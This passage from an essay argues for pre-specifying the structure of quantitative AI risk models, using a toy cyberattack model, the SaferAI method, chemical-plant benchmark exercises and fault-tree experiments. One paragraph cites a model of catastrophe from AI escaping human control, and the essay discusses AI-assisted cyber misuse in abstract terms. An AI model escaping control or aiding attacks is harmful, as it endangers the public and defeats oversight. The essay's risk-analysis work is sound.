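# Pre-specifying the structure of an AI risk model before estimating its parameters

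## What a quantitative AI risk model contains and what preregistration is

A quantitative AI risk model is a set of events that lead from an AI system to a harm, with rules for combining their probabilities and sizes into an estimate, such as the damage to expect in a year or the chance of one very bad event. Such models are new in AI, but other industries have used them for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large-scale one, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. They are attractive for AI because a decision about releasing a system depends on how much harm is likely to follow, and a test score shows only what the system can do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to model systemic risks by "state of the art" methods, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that there is no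 consensus on what those methods are.

Building a risk model therefore involves many choices, and a builder who has already seen the result can let it influence those choices. Experimental scientists had the same problem when analysing data, and many of them adopted preregistration. Before they look at the results, they write down what they will test and how, in a dated record that they cannot secretly change. Pre-specification is the broader term for fixing any choices in writing before anyone knows the results that those choices could influence.

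### A toy model

Take an invented case. Twenty actors might use an AI system to cause a certain harm, and each makes two attempts a year. An attempt has four steps, which succeed with probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, and it fails unless all four succeed. Each success does $5 million of damage. What the steps are does not matter here. The arithmetic is short:

- attempts per year: 20 × 2 = 40
- probability that an attempt succeeds: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03
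- expected successes per year: 40 × 0.03 = 1.2
- expected damage per year: 1.2 × $5 million = $6 million

Suppose the people responsible have set a tolerance of $10 million a year. The estimated risk is $4 million below that, so it is acceptable.

The calculation used seven numbers, which are the model's parameters: the number of actors, the number of attempts, four probabilities and the damage. Everything else is the model's structure. This includes the decomposition, which divides the harm into parts that someone can estimate separately. Here, it counts actors separately from attempts and splits each attempt into four steps, though three or nine might also have worked. The structure also includes the rule that all the steps must succeed, the assumption that every success does the same damage, and the choice of dollars per year as the unit. Whatever the builder left out, such as defenders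 who learn from the first attack, is part of the structure too. Jackson and colleagues use the word "architecture" for the choices made before any parameter has a value, and warn that these are hard to revisit later.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) builds its models of AI-assisted cyberattacks from the same four factors as the toy model: how many actors there are, how often each one tries, how likely each required step is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. Its six-step method, developed at the research organisation SaferAI, replaces each single number with a range of plausible values. A computer draws one value for every parameter, calculates the total damage, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible damages. The toy model uses single numbers because they are easier to follow, and the distinction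 between structure and parameters is the same in both cases.

Risk models mostly use two rules to combine probabilities. When every step has to succeed, the model multiplies the steps' probabilities. Engineers draw this as an AND gate in a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the unwanted event and works back to its causes. When any one of several routes is enough, they draw an OR gate, and the probability that at least one route works is one minus the probability that they all fail.

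P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

The 0.5 in the toy model's first step could come from two alternative routes with probabilities 0.2 and 0.375, since 1 − 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The OR rule also applies across attempts. With 40 attempts a year and a 0.03 chance of success in each, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.97⁴⁰, or about 70%. The model therefore yields both "$6 million a year" and "a 70% chance of at least one success", and choosing which to put in the headline is another structural choice.

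Both rules hold only under a condition. Multiplying the probabilities of two steps works if the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the other. If the toy model's first two steps are independent, an attempt gets past both 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time. But if both steps need the same skill, so that anyone who could manage the second could also manage the first, 40% of attempts get past both. Multiplication still works if the second number is the probability of the second step given that the first has succeeded, which here is 0.8 (0.5 × 0.8 = 40%). Murray and colleagues define their step probabilities this way.

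That accounts for dependence between the steps, but not for other dependencies. For instance, one would expect more actors to try when success is more likely, but Murray and colleagues say they do not model this. They also set to zero the "leak" term, which would normally allow for routes to the harm that nobody has thought of. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models assume that parameters are independent. They call this assumption "rarely justified" because AI capabilities tend to rise together, so a system that is good at writing malware is probably good at evading detection too. Modelers still assume independence because modeling the correlations takes much more work. Seven parameters make 21 pairs, each of which might need its own correlation, and ten make 45.

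### Where the numbers come from

An actuary can use flood records to model floods, but most parameters of an AI risk model have no comparable data. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons: historical data are lacking, and nobody can test AI systems under conditions close enough to real use. There are many benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring AI systems, but Jackson and colleagues regard them as useful mainly for showing that a capability is present. Modellers also need to know how often people will use the capability and with what effect, so they ask experts.

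In the SaferAI method, the question is roughly, "If a given benchmark task is the hardest one an AI system can solve, how likely is a criminal group with full access to that system to complete this step of the attack?" The benchmark score is a key risk indicator, a measurement of an AI system that helps to set a parameter, and the expert's answer turns the score into a probability. Answering for every parameter of one model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. The panels are small. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion paper that applies the method, used nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI in one scenario, and language models as stand-in experts to produce estimates at scale. A single specialist reviewed each of the models of attacks without AI.

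A figure like the toy model's 0.3 will therefore usually be the pooled opinion of a few people about a situation none has observed. It can still be useful, and when data are sparse there may be little else to go on. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the proper use and limits of expert judgement in this field as underexplored. Touzet and colleagues add that putting numbers on a risk always involves judgement, and warn against giving a figure extra weight because it looks precise.

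### Preregistration

Medicine adopted preregistration before psychology and economics did. Those who run clinical trials have long had to specify in advance what data they will collect and how they will analyse them, and the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, now holds over half a million entries. Psychology and economics followed after many published findings failed to replicate. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported its attempt to repeat 100 published studies. According to Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results but only 36% of the repetitions did, with effects about half as large. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) cites a 2006 check of one economics journal in which 14 of 62 empirical studies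 could be replicated. This "replication crisis" led to a reform movement, and preregistration was among its most widely endorsed measures. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) describes preregistration as widespread in experimental psychology, medicine and economics after a decade of growth.

According to *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, a researcher must specify the design and analysis in advance, post the plan where others can find it before observing any outcomes, and afterwards report every analysis in the plan. The last requirement matters as much as the others, because a researcher who registers ten analyses and reports only the best one regains most of the freedom that preregistration is meant to remove.

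One problem that preregistration targets is "p-hacking", or choosing the analysis after seeing the data. Researchers commonly accept a one-in-20 chance of a false alarm when there is nothing to find. Someone who runs 20 independent tests on pure noise has, by the OR rule above, a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of at least one "significant" finding, and can then publish that test alone. This need not be dishonest. At each choice (which participants to exclude, when to stop, what to count as the outcome) several options are defensible, and a researcher who hopes for a certain result will tend to judge the option that produces it the most reasonable. Vaccaro demonstrates the problem by testing whether language models show anchoring, the pull that an irrelevant number exerts on a later estimate. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, which varied in details such as the choice of model, the prompt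 and the treatment of outliers, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, none, or the reverse.

The other fault is presenting an after-the-fact hypothesis as a prediction, which psychologists call HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". *Measuring transparency in the social sciences* explains why this is circular. The researcher searches a dataset, finds a relationship, and then "tests" it as a hypothesis on the same data, a test it could hardly fail. Wagenmakers, Dutilh and Sarafoglou (2018), in *The Creativity-Verification Cycle in Psychological Science*, present preregistration as a way for researchers to protect themselves from hindsight bias and confirmation bias, to which they are as prone as anyone else.

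Preregistration allows exploration but requires researchers to label it, so that readers can tell a test of a prediction from a search for one. Lee, Criss and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Modeling in Cognitive Science*, extended the idea from experiments to models of the mind. They recommend registering which models a study will compare and the criteria it will use to judge them. Researchers disagree about how well this suits modelling, which proceeds by trial and revision.

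### Where the analogy holds and where it strains

Risk modelers face the same temptation as experimenters to search for a result they like. Vaccaro argues that the danger of such a search depends on how many defensible choices there are and how much time and money it takes to try them. Experiments on people offer many choices, but each trial is slow and expensive. Experiments on AI agents offer at least as many, and each trial takes seconds and costs pennies. Changing a risk model in a spreadsheet takes even less. Once the experts have answered, a modeler can replace an AND with an OR for free, and the new total overwrites the old one.

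Health economics provides some evidence that this worry is more than theoretical. Its models estimate what a treatment costs for each additional year of life in good health, and buyers compare that figure with a threshold, just as the toy model's $6 million is compared with a tolerance of $10 million. *Characterizing the Validity and Real-World Utility of Health Technology Assessments in Healthcare* (2019) says that these models "require untestable assumptions", as AI risk models do. Xie and Zhou (2022) compared thousands of such analyses, about nine in ten of them model-based, and found that the cost per healthy year was 33% lower in industry-sponsored studies than in the rest. *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis* reports that 78.7% of the sponsored analyses fell below the common threshold of $50,000, compared with 65.4% of the others.

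The gap could arise without anyone manipulating a model, because companies may pay for studies only of products that they expect to do well, or withhold results they dislike. *Protocol for economic evaluation alongside the IMPLEMENT cluster randomised controlled trial* discusses an earlier set of suspicious findings and says that sponsors were probably suppressing results or analysts were "gaming" their models to meet a target. It also makes a distinction relevant to AI. Registering every study would expose suppression, but only close scrutiny of the methods would limit gaming, and published descriptions had not been detailed enough to allow that. Health economists have been slow to act on such proposals. They called for a registry of decision models in 2010, and Sampson and Wrightson (2017) repeated the call in *Model registration* because nobody had set one up.

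The analogy with clinical trials is imperfect because a risk model's data can depend on its structure. The structure corresponds to a trial's analysis, expert judgements and test scores correspond to its data, and the computed estimate corresponds to its result. But patients' outcomes don't depend on how they are analysed, so a statistician can run ten analyses on the same records. If a modeller changes how a risk model is broken into steps, the old numbers no longer fit. Someone has to supply probabilities for the new steps, and if the experts are no longer available, that person is likely to be the modeller. Choosing a structure after the fact can therefore introduce new data, which is arguably worse than the problem preregistration was meant to fix.

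An AI risk model also usually has no dataset to keep unseen. Researchers register a trial's plan before the outcomes exist, so they cannot know the results. But a modeller who knows the field may guess the toy model's four probabilities fairly well before any expert has replied, and can multiply them to estimate the result. Test scores are often public too. Murray and colleagues select only benchmarks on which the leading systems still score well below the maximum. This rule is reasonable, but applying it requires looking up the scores. Since modellers cannot be expected to start in complete ignorance, a plan for a risk model has to record what its builder already knew.

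There are precedents for preregistering a model. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* accepts that researchers will almost always have to explore their data a little before they register anything. *When Can Orthodontic Over-Treatment Be Measured?* registered the form of its model, its prior assumptions and its decision thresholds, and named the specific British, Norwegian and German figures that its researchers had already inspected. Plans for collecting opinions can also be registered. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, a guide for studies that use a panel's views as data, recommends, but does not require, registering in advance so that readers can see what changed between the plan and the published consensus.

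A harder problem is the lack of an outcome to check the estimate against. Data can contradict a preregistered hypothesis, but they are unlikely to contradict an estimate of $6 million a year, and least likely to contradict an estimate for a catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model cannot be shown to be valid until someone has tested it against outcomes, and that the purpose of these models is to help prevent the outcomes that would test them. In psychology, preregistration is supposed to protect the one-in-20 rate of false alarms, but a risk model has no such rate. Even there, *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that valid statistical inference does not require preregistration. The case for registering a risk model has to rest on a simpler benefit. Readers who know that the structure came before the estimate can rule out that it was changed to bring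 the estimate below the tolerance, although the structure may still be wrong.

Outcomes may become available for a few parameters. Murray and colleagues hope to preregister their models' predictions about the results of uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without an AI system. Ordinary preregistration applies here because the modeller does not control the experiment's result. Such a study would provide evidence about the probabilities of the steps, but not about how many actors there are or how often they will try.

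## How far the choice of structure can move the estimate

Drawing up a plan takes time, and keeping to it rules out choices the modeller might later want to make. This is worthwhile only if those choices can change the estimate by a lot. In the toy model they can, even when the average probability of each step stays the same.

### Five structures for one harm

Suppose that ten of the toy model's twenty actors are skilled and ten are not. The skilled actors get past the four steps with probabilities 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, and the unskilled ones with 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, but multiplying them no longer gives the chance of success:

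- a skilled actor's attempt: 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.192
- an unskilled actor's attempt: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0008
- the average attempt: (0.192 + 0.0008) ÷ 2 = 0.0964

The new value, 0.0964, is more than three times the original 0.03. It raises the expected damage from $6 million a year to about $19.3 million (40 × 0.0964 × $5 million).

Skill is a shared cause here because it raises the chance of success at every step. Skilled actors make 80% of the attempts that get past the first step, so the second step succeeds 52% of the time rather than the average 40%. Of the attempts that reach them, the third step succeeds 75% of the time and the fourth 49%. An expert who gives these conditional figures will reach the right total, but one who pictures an average attacker at each step will give the averages, and the total will be too low by a factor of three.

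The builder might also have missed a way in. If a second, independent route works in 2% of attempts, the OR rule gives 1 − 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.0494, or $9.88 million a year, which is $120,000 below the tolerance. If that route worked in 2.1% of attempts, the estimate would exceed the tolerance.

Other changes lower the estimate. In the original model, attackers can use the same method all year, however often it works. If defenders block it after the first success, attackers can succeed only once a year. The chance of that success is still 70%, so the expected damage falls to $3.5 million.

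| Structure | Expected damage per year | Within the $10 million tolerance? |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders block the method after one success | $3.5 million | Yes |
| Original model | $6.0 million | Yes |
| Second route added | $9.9 million | Barely |
| Actors differ in skill | $19.3 million | No |
| Actors differ in skill and have a second route | $22.9 million | No |

A sensible person could defend any of the five. How much one structural choice matters also depends on the others. If defenders block the method after one success, letting the actors differ in skill raises the estimate only from $3.5 million to $4.9 million, because there can be at most one success.

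Whether to model timing is another choice that can change the estimate. One model, like the toy model, is a chain of steps, ending in a catastrophe from AI that has escaped human control. With answers from a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk, the chain gives a probability of 9.8%. A rebuilt version keeps the steps but treats them as a race, in which a solution to the control problem or an unrelated disaster may come first. It gives 6.7%, about a third less. The respondents' median date was 2054 to 2057 for a catastrophe and 2060 for a solution. The solution therefore comes a few years too late if everything happens on its median date, but it sometimes comes in time if a computer draws the dates from the full range of answers.

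Part of the missing probability went to other disasters rather than to good outcomes. The race also needed dates that the chain did not, so the two versions use slightly different data. The race's builder was looking for a neglected assumption that would change the result, so the average structural change may well move the estimate by less than a third.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

The chemical industry provides evidence of how far competent analysts differ. Between 1998 and 2001, seven teams separately analysed the risks of the same ammonia store for ASSURANCE, a project funded by the European Union. The teams included the British safety regulator, a large consultancy and several research institutes. The store had one refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes and ten smaller pressurised tanks, and took deliveries by ship, truck and pipeline. All seven teams had the same documents and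 could visit the site once. Six estimated how often each accident would happen, and the seventh counted how many independent things would have to go wrong first. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares the results and traces the causes of the differences.

Five teams estimated how often a certain ten-inch pipe would rupture. Their estimates ranged from 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ a year (once in 50 million years) to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ a year (once in 2,500 years), a factor of 20,000.

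The teams' basic failure rates per metre of pipe lay within a factor of about two. But one team considered 10 metres of pipe and two considered 900, and one assumed that the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year while another assumed 8,000. The lowest estimate is roughly 100 metres × 10⁻⁷ failures per metre per year × 20/8,760 of the year. The team with the highest estimate considered the shortest length of pipe, but it also allowed for damage from external impacts, which dominated its total.

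Lauridsen and colleagues then had the teams redo the calculation for 10 metres of pipe in use for 8,000 hours a year. The range shrank to between 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ and 4.6 × 10⁻⁶, a factor of about six. So the factor of 20,000 is a poor guide to ordinary practice, where an analyst can ask the plant's staff how long the pipe is. Lauridsen and colleagues attributed much of the larger spread to limited contact with the staff and ambiguous descriptions of the accidents. An AI risk model can be just as ambiguous. If one expert counts every fraudulent email as an attempt and another counts a whole campaign, their answers may differ by a factor of thousands even if they agree on the underlying facts.

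Shared facts did not narrow the range for every event. For the rupture of the arm that unloads ammonia from trucks, the new estimates still ran from 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.1 × 10⁻³ a year, a factor of 14,000. The spread came from one team's decomposition of the event into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Generic failure data covered only the first, so the team had to guess the other three. Those guesses made up most of its total, which was 350 times the next highest estimate. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic, and perhaps it was, but the other teams may have left out real causes. The project compared the teams' estimates with one another and not with accident records, so it can't show which team was right.

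According to Lauridsen and colleagues, the other ranges fell to a factor of roughly 10 to 100, but their table shows three more exceptions. The estimates for a ruptured ship's tank still differed by a factor of about 250, and those for the ship's unloading arm by a factor of about 600. The range for a bursting truck tank grew from a factor of about 150 to more than 3,000.

Even specialists interpreted the same term differently. For the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that the tank vanished and released everything at once, others assumed that the inner tank broke but the concrete wall around it held the liquid, and one assumed that 40% of the roof gave way. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the sources of uncertainty by importance and gave the definition of the scenario five stars, more than any of the failure frequencies.

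They could not separate the effect of structure on the spread from the effect of parameters, because the teams' models contained different events and could not all be run on the same inputs. Lauridsen and colleagues also cite an earlier European exercise in which each team's own error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams. A simulation that varies the parameters of a single structure, as SaferAI's does, probably understates the uncertainty in the same way.

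The teams agreed more closely on how the accidents ranked by likelihood. All six that used probabilities put the bursting of a truck's tank among the least likely events, and four of them ranked an accident with the ship's unloading arm as the most likely. The seventh team, which counted safeguards without considering how strong they were, ranked these two in almost the opposite order. So an analyst who estimates frequencies, rather than only counting safeguards, may get them wrong by a factor of 100 and still rank the accidents in about the right order.

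Every team that calculated this risk also found it intolerable. For accidents expected once in 100,000 years, the teams' estimates of the number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000, and the Dutch criterion allowed 10. Lauridsen and colleagues had deliberately placed too many people around the plant. A disagreement by a factor of 100 doesn't change the decision when every estimate is on the same side of the limit, but it matters a great deal when a builder expects the estimate to fall near the limit, as with the toy model.

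Later, nine organisations assessed an imaginary hydrogen filling station, each using its usual method. Ham, Marangon and colleagues, in *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods*, report that one group placed more than 20 scenarios in the red zone ("act now") of its risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity, while another placed every scenario in the green zone ("acceptable"). This was partly because the two groups had divided the axes differently, so the scale on which a model reports its answer is also a structural choice that can affect the conclusion. The organisations also disagreed about the physics, with estimates of the probability that escaping hydrogen would not ignite ranging from 0 to 0.85. The results varied so much that Ham and colleagues could not identify which assumptions were responsible, and they added a second round with prescribed scenarios.

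### What people forget when a branch is missing

Structure can also change the numbers that experts supply. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment that the three had published two years earlier, on a fault tree for a car that will not start. The full tree had six branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Ninety-three students saw the full tree. Two smaller groups saw trees with three branches removed, along with a warning that the branches shown probably did not cover every possibility.

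Anyone who noticed that branches were missing should have moved their share to "all other problems". With the full tree, the students gave "other" 7.8%, the starting system 19.5%, the ignition 14.4% and mischief 5.1%. Removing the last three should have raised "other" to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. The experimenters repeated the test on professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

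| Who saw the pruned tree | Missing branches | Share that "other" should have had | Share it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That is a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share to "other", compared with about 16% for students who saw the same pruned tree. But the groups of mechanics were small, and even they left most of the missing share unaccounted for. In a further study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start.

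In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) later tested three explanations of the effect. They found that people fail to think of causes the tree does not show and are unsure which branch a cause belongs to. Trust in whoever drew the tree did not explain the effect. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate, though they too failed to adjust completely.

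Adding an "all other routes" category to an AI risk model will not make up for leaving out important routes, because experts will assign it too little probability. Murray and colleagues set the leak term to zero, which omits this category.

Splitting a branch of the model can move the estimate, as can leaving one out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), in *Fault Trees Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation*, a reprint of the 1978 paper, found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* describes the likely mechanism, which is that people start by giving every listed possibility an equal chance and then adjust too little. If people are asked whether an attacker will get in by phishing or by some other means, their starting point for phishing is 50%. If "some other means"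 is split into three, it drops to 25%. Knowledge of the subject reduced this bias, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

Fischhoff and colleagues also varied the amount of detail in the whole tree or in some of its branches, but this had only small effects. So the list of routes and the places where the model splits them deserve more attention in a plan than the amount of detail about each route.

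### The lowest of five

A modeller who tries several structures and reports the one whose estimate they like best introduces an error of a predictable size. Suppose there are five defensible structures, and their estimates are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. About two-thirds of such estimates lie within a factor of 3.2 (10^0.5) of the median.

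To find how low the lowest of n estimates will be, take n draws from a standard normal distribution, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average of the lowest draw is

E(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) [1 − Φ(x)]ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the density of the distribution at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The term in brackets is the probability that any given one of the other draws is higher than x. Its power is n − 1 because all the other draws must be higher than x, and the factor of n is there because any of the n draws could be the lowest.

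The lowest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.163 standard deviations below the mean. One standard deviation here is half an order of magnitude, so a modeller who reports only the lowest of five structures understates the typical estimate by 0.58 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3.8. With two structures the factor is 1.9, and with ten it is 5.9. Someone who wanted to alarm the public could report the highest of the five and overstate the typical estimate by the same 3.8, and the two reports would then differ by a factor of almost 15.

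The effect on a decision can be larger than these factors suggest. If the typical estimate is $20 million a year, twice the tolerance, a structure chosen blindly has a 27% chance of giving an estimate below the $10 million tolerance. With five structures chosen this way, the chance that at least one gives an estimate below it is 1 − 0.73⁵, or about 80%. The same arithmetic applies to the 20 tests on pure noise and to other choices that someone makes after seeing a result, such as how to score an AI safety test.

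A modeller can bias the result without computing all five estimates, by stopping at the first one that passes. A modeller who gets $19.3 million will probably look for mistakes, and may find that the model ignores defenders, while one who gets $6 million has less reason to look. Even if each correction improves the model, the final estimate will still be too low on average, because the modeller searched for mistakes only while the answer was unwelcome.

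The factor of 3.8 assumes a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, which nobody has measured for AI. ASSURANCE allows a rough check. If six teams draw from a normal distribution, the distance from the lowest to the highest averages about 2.5 standard deviations. Most ranges in the second round were between one and two orders of magnitude, which implies a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude, consistent with the assumed value. But the teams also differed in their failure data, and one person's five structures will probably have more in common than the work of separate organisations. The five versions of the toy model have a standard deviation of about a third of an order of magnitude, which would reduce the factor to about 2.5. That would still be enough to move the toy model's estimate across its tolerance in either direction.

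### Telling tuning from honest disagreement

These results show how far a modeller could move an estimate by choosing a different structure, but they don't show that anyone does so deliberately. The ASSURANCE teams had no obvious reason to want a low figure for an anonymous plant, yet their estimates still differed by large factors. Because honest work can produce a spread this wide, an estimate at the bottom of the range doesn't prove that its builder tuned it to be low.

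The direction in which estimates differ is better evidence of tuning, because honest disagreement should scatter them on both sides of the typical estimate, while tuning pushes them towards the answer somebody wants. Signs of tuning would include a gap between the estimates of modellers who have a stake in the answer and those of modellers who have none, or a cluster of estimates just inside a tolerance. The sponsored studies in health economics show such a gap, though selective funding could also explain it.

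A dated series of drafts would be better evidence, because it would show what the modeller changed after seeing each estimate. Suppose one model's estimate fell from $22.9 million to $9.9 million over several revisions, and the revisions then stopped. A reader would have good reason to be suspicious, but would still have to check whether each revision had corrected a real mistake.

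## Writing the plan for the model's structure

A reader can tell a correction from tuning only by knowing what the modeller originally intended. For the structure of a risk model, a plan has to answer eleven questions:

1. What quantity will the model estimate, and in what unit?
2. What period does the estimate cover?
3. Which scenarios will the model include?
4. When will the modeller stop splitting steps into smaller ones?
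5. Which rule combines the steps?
6. Which parameters depend on one another, and how?
7. How much probability goes to routes that nobody has modelled?
8. Which key risk indicator, if any, informs each parameter?
9. What type of distribution represents the uncertainty about each parameter?
10. How will the computer simulate the total?
11. What decision will the estimate inform, and which results would change it?

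The SaferAI method is one example of the answers a plan can give. Its six steps are to choose scenarios, build a model of each, estimate the risk without AI, choose benchmarks to represent what AI can do, ask experts how AI at each level of ability would change the parameters, and combine the experts' answers by simulation. Every step involves choices that another competent modeller could have made differently. Murray and colleagues openly discuss many of these "forks in the road", and nothing suggests that they chose any option for its effect on the estimates. Some of their choices raise the estimates and others lower them.

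### The question, the unit and the period

Murray and colleagues measure harm as economic damage in dollars per year. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges that cyberattacks can also cause psychological harm, physical harm and death. A modeller could reasonably count these too, which would raise the estimate most for attacks on targets such as hospitals.

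The unit "dollars per year" does not fully define the question. The SaferAI estimates assume that every attacker in a scenario uses AI and has full access to its dangerous capabilities, as if no safeguard worked. A model that added a step for getting past safeguards would give a lower figure.

The added risk from AI also depends on the baseline. SaferAI compares attackers who use AI with attackers who get no real benefit from it. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found that most AI companies' safety frameworks instead compare a new AI system with existing ones. Suppose attacks would cause $2 million of damage a year without AI, $5 million with existing systems and $6 million with the new one. The added risk is $4 million a year from SaferAI's baseline and $1 million from the companies'. Jackson and colleagues warn that the companies'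 approach can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

How well a predictive model appears to perform can depend heavily on the measure used. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* describes an attempt to predict how often people would repost a social media post. A model that predicted only whether a post would get at least ten reposts was right almost 100% of the time, because few posts get that many. When the task was to predict the number of reposts, the model explained only about 35% of the variation.

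The SaferAI estimates cover the next 12 months. Choosing a longer period would raise the chance of at least one success, which in the toy model is 70% over one year and 97% over three. It would also make it harder to defend the assumption that attackers and defenders keep their present methods. A plan could say:

> The estimate is the expected economic damage, in US dollars, between 1 January and 31 December 2027 if every attacker has unrestricted use of the AI system. It is compared with the expected damage over the same period if attackers use no AI.

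### Choosing the scenarios

Five levels of attacker, 16 sectors of the economy and seven types of attack make 560 combinations, far too many to model in detail. The SaferAI researchers reduced them to nine scenarios, revising the list several times with four cybersecurity experts. They favoured attacks that had been common, and removed unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates and attacks where they expected AI to help very little.

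Leaving scenarios out lowers the estimate of total risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson et al.) reports the view that many current methods therefore give only a lower bound. But removing attacks that AI would help little with raises the average increase in risk per scenario. The companion report estimates that the best AI systems of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The proportion would probably be lower in a random sample of the 560.

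Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours familiar attacks and could miss new ones that AI makes possible. They think this may be justified for a 12-month estimate. Another modeller could reserve a few places for attacks with no precedent, which would probably raise the estimate and would certainly make it less certain. A plan could say:

> Two reviewers will independently score each of the 560 combinations from 0 to 5 for both past frequency and possible damage. The model will include the nine with the highest totals. Nobody will select scenarios by the expected effect of AI.

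### Splitting and combining the steps

Murray and colleagues split a step until they judge that an expert can estimate each part and that the model captures the different ways AI could help. They stop earlier if data exist for the whole step but not for its parts, or if naming particular methods would add more error than letting the expert consider them all together. They also leave out steps that help an attacker but are not essential, and steps that would count the same failure twice.

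Splitting a step can move the estimate in either direction. Suppose a modeller divides the toy model's first step, which has a probability of 0.5, into two. The estimate stays the same only if the experts give the two parts probabilities that multiply to 0.5, such as about 0.71 each. If they give each part 0.8, the estimate rises from $6 million to $7.7 million, and if they give each 0.6, it falls to $4.3 million. Splitting a step into alternative methods is more likely to lower the estimate, because the list will probably omit some methods that an expert would have allowed for when judging the step as a whole.

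A modeller could also skip the decomposition and ask experts to estimate the yearly damage directly. Their answers could account for things the model leaves out, such as defenders' reactions. But the experts might be imagining different attacks without anyone noticing, and a single total doesn't show which step to defend.

"Until an expert can estimate it" is a sensible working guide, but two modellers could follow it and produce different models. A plan needs something that an outsider can check:

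> The model starts with four steps. The modeller will split a step only if at least two of three reviewers say in writing that they cannot estimate it as a whole, and will not split the parts again.

SaferAI uses the AND and OR rules, plus a third rule, CHOICE, for cases where any of several methods would work but an attacker can try only one. The toy model's first step had two routes, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.375, which the OR rule combined into 0.5. If attackers have to choose one route and always pick the better one, the step's probability is 0.375 and the estimate falls to $4.5 million. If they choose at random, the probability is 0.2875 and the estimate is about $3.5 million. So a plan that uses CHOICE also has to specify how attackers choose.

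All three rules treat a step as either a complete success or a complete failure. Allowing for partial success would raise the estimate if half-finished attacks also do damage. A plan could say:

> An attacker can try both routes through step 1 in the same attempt, so the OR rule applies. An attack does no damage unless it completes all four steps.

### Dependence and unmodelled routes

The SaferAI experts estimate each step assuming that the previous one has succeeded. It would be safer to word the assumption as "all earlier steps have succeeded", because an expert who thinks only about the previous step may forget how skilled an attacker must be to have got that far.

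The model could instead represent the attacker's skill explicitly, as a shared cause of success at several steps. It could also use a copula, a mathematical function that links parameters without specifying why they are correlated. Murray and colleagues describe both options but kept their cyber models simpler. Allowing for skill usually raises the estimate, as it did in the toy model, unless the experts' conditional answers already reflect it.

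SaferAI's models also leave out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. The experts' estimates of how many attackers there would be at each level of AI ability capture some of it, and modelling the rest would raise the estimates for the easiest attacks. A simple plan could say:

> Each probability is the share of attempts that succeed at its step, out of those that succeeded at all earlier steps. The number of attackers does not depend on these probabilities.

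Murray and colleagues' leak term of zero was a simplification, and they do not claim to have included every route. Any other value would raise the estimate. If L is the chance that an attempt succeeds by an unmodelled route, the toy model's chance of success becomes

P = 1 − (1 − L)(1 − 0.03)

With L at 1%, P is about 0.04 and the expected damage is $7.9 million. Nobody knows the true value of L, and the car experiments suggest that experts would set it too low. But a modeller can calculate how large it would have to be to change the decision. The toy model reaches its $10 million tolerance when L is 2.1%, or about one attempt in 50, and readers can judge for themselves whether that is plausible. A plan could say:

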